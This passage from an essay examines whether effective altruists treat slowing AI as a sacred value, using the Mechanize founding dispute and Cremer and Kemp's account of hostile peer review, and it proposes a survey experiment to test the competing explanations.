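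The second sign is anger at people for deliberating. Barnett had deliberated in public for years, but the worst accusations came after he founded the company. Some earlier replies were sharp. In February 2024, a commenter compared his argument for creating huge populations of AIs to a movie villain's monologue, but later apologized for seeming hostile and offered to continue the discussion. If even considering the trade was forbidden, it is hard to explain why the worst accusations came so late. A defender of Barnett's claim could reply that effective altruists also value open debate, so they might hold back their anger until somebody acts.

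The sign of a sacred value that fits best is insensitivity to quantity. People condemned or defended Mechanize without estimating how much it would speed AI up. Suppose it had a 5% chance of bringing superintelligence one month closer, and each year of extra preparation would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The company would then raise the risk by about 0.004 percentage points, an expected loss of about 340,000 of the people now alive. But superintelligence would also arrive a day and a half sooner on average, which would save about 260,000 people if it ended ordinary deaths. On these invented figures, Mechanize does slightly more harm than good, and a small change in the figures would reverse the result. But people in online arguments rarely calculate anything, so the lack of an estimate is only weak evidence that the numbers wouldn't have mattered to them.

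Broken trust explains why Epoch's funding came up so often and why the founding of a company mattered more than years of argument. It doesn't explain why some people still found the accusation credible after Barnett denied it and nobody produced evidence. Leong's reasons were that members had been too quick to believe OpenAI and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, and that Barnett's promise to make no "meaningful" use of earlier work was vague. Those are reasonable grounds for asking questions, but not for calling someone a traitor.

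It also doesn't explain Elmore's reaction to Joe Carlsmith, a former Open Philanthropy researcher who announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic. Elmore's *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry” in FOOM Magazine* quotes a journalist's account of her one-word comment, "Sellout." She told Shapira that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic. This is a general rule about AI companies that applies whether or not anyone has misled a funder.

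A simpler explanation is that many members expected Mechanize to do harm. Someone who believes a former colleague is making human extinction more likely has a reason to be angry without holding anything sacred, just as people get angry at drunk drivers. Ozzie Gooen compared Mechanize to a group that calls itself effective altruist and pays for advertisements attacking GiveWell to slow population growth, which other members would resent for undoing their work. The expectation of harm explains most of the criticism, including Nanda's, but not the word "traitor".

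### Cremer and Kemp's account of pressure

When Thorstad, Grilo and Lewis made estimates unfavorable to existential risk work, members debated the estimates on the Forum with figures of their own. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who also criticized this work, described a much less welcoming response.

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp called the study of global catastrophes vital but argued that existing methods weren't fit for purpose and might increase the danger. They criticized what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they considered the most influential in the field, for building contestable moral values into its analysis of risk. They also wanted a more diverse group of researchers and policy to be decided more democratically.

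In a Forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that the paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. She and Kemp had chosen about half of the reviewers because they expected them to disagree. Many reviewers gave careful and respectful help. Others accused the two of bad intentions, and some tried to stop them from publishing, largely for fear of offending important funders. Senior scholars warned in private that people who criticized central figures could lose grants from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors. They said that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism.

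The public replies were much friendlier. MacAskill apologized for what they had been through and offered to help fund critical work. A funder whom other commenters called Nick promised not to hold such criticism against anyone. Another commenter said that whoever gave the warnings hadn't spoken for Open Philanthropy, and the head of EA Funds, another grantmaker, said it was interested in paying for critiques.

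Other readers thought the reviewers had good reason to be unhappy. One, posting as Rubi, complained that the paper covered too much and often asserted its claims without arguing for them. For example, it questioned the idea of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones but didn't present the case in favor. Cremer answered that the paper was meant to list open questions across the field. Rubi also wrote that funders have a responsibility to limit the reach of harmful, mistaken arguments. Several people objected strongly, saying members should answer bad ideas rather than suppress them.

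Accusing critics of bad intentions is one component of moral outrage, so this account supports the sacred-value explanation more than the Mechanize dispute does. But the reviewers are anonymous and haven't given their side, and Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified. Fear of losing a grant can also silence people even when no sacred value is involved, just as researchers who depend on a drug company can avoid criticizing its products.

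The funders' public promises not to retaliate don't settle the matter either, because such promises are easy to make and an applicant who doesn't get a grant rarely learns exactly why. Some members told Cremer and Kemp that they agreed with the paper but didn't want their names connected with it, so even a sincere funder might never hear from them.

### What a survey experiment would add

Public disputes are a poor sample of how a community reacts, because people rarely discuss calm reactions, such as reading an unwelcome argument and going back to work. People remember the Mechanize argument because somebody used the word "traitor". About fifteen people took part in the main exchange, which probably didn't include former members or people who kept quiet because they needed a grant.

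Opinion surveys don't show whether members treat AI safety as a sacred value. A commenter on *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, a farewell post attacking the Forum's members, cited a survey in which only 5% of the site's users wanted to accelerate AI. Support that low could result from sacred values or from a shared estimate of the danger.

An experiment modeled on Tetlock's could separate the two. Half of the members would read the story from the proposed study of newcomers, in which a grantmaker decides, either quickly or slowly, not to move money from AI safety to malaria nets. The other half would read the same story with the two causes swapped. Both groups would then judge the grantmaker.

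If members disliked slow decisions equally whether AI safety stood to gain or lose money, they would be impatient with hesitation in general. If they disliked them only when AI safety stood to lose money, that would be good evidence that they protect it from comparison with other causes. A study of about 500 members would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the two cases.

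A second set of stories could test the explanations of the Mechanize dispute by describing a researcher with an idea for a company that would speed up AI.

| Change to the story | If slowing AI is sacred | If the objection is broken trust | If the objection is expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher considers the company for six months instead of an afternoon, then drops it | More anger | Little change | Little change |
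| AI safety donors paid for the researcher's earlier work, and the researcher founds the company | Little change | More anger | Little change |
| The company would bring advanced AI forward by a year instead of a day | Little change | Little change | More anger |

Refusal to fund or advise the founder would be a poor measure of punishment, because members might only want to avoid helping the company. The researchers would do better to ask whether members would hire the founder to manage a malaria charity's accounts. Refusing to do that would not slow AI, although a member might also refuse because they thought the founder had deceived donors.

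Many effective altruists know Tetlock's work and might recognize the test, or give the answer they think a good reasoner would give. The study should therefore also ask each participant how other members would react to the grantmaker or the founder. If most participants reported little anger themselves but expected a lot from others, members could be keeping quiet about AI because they overestimate how angry others would be.
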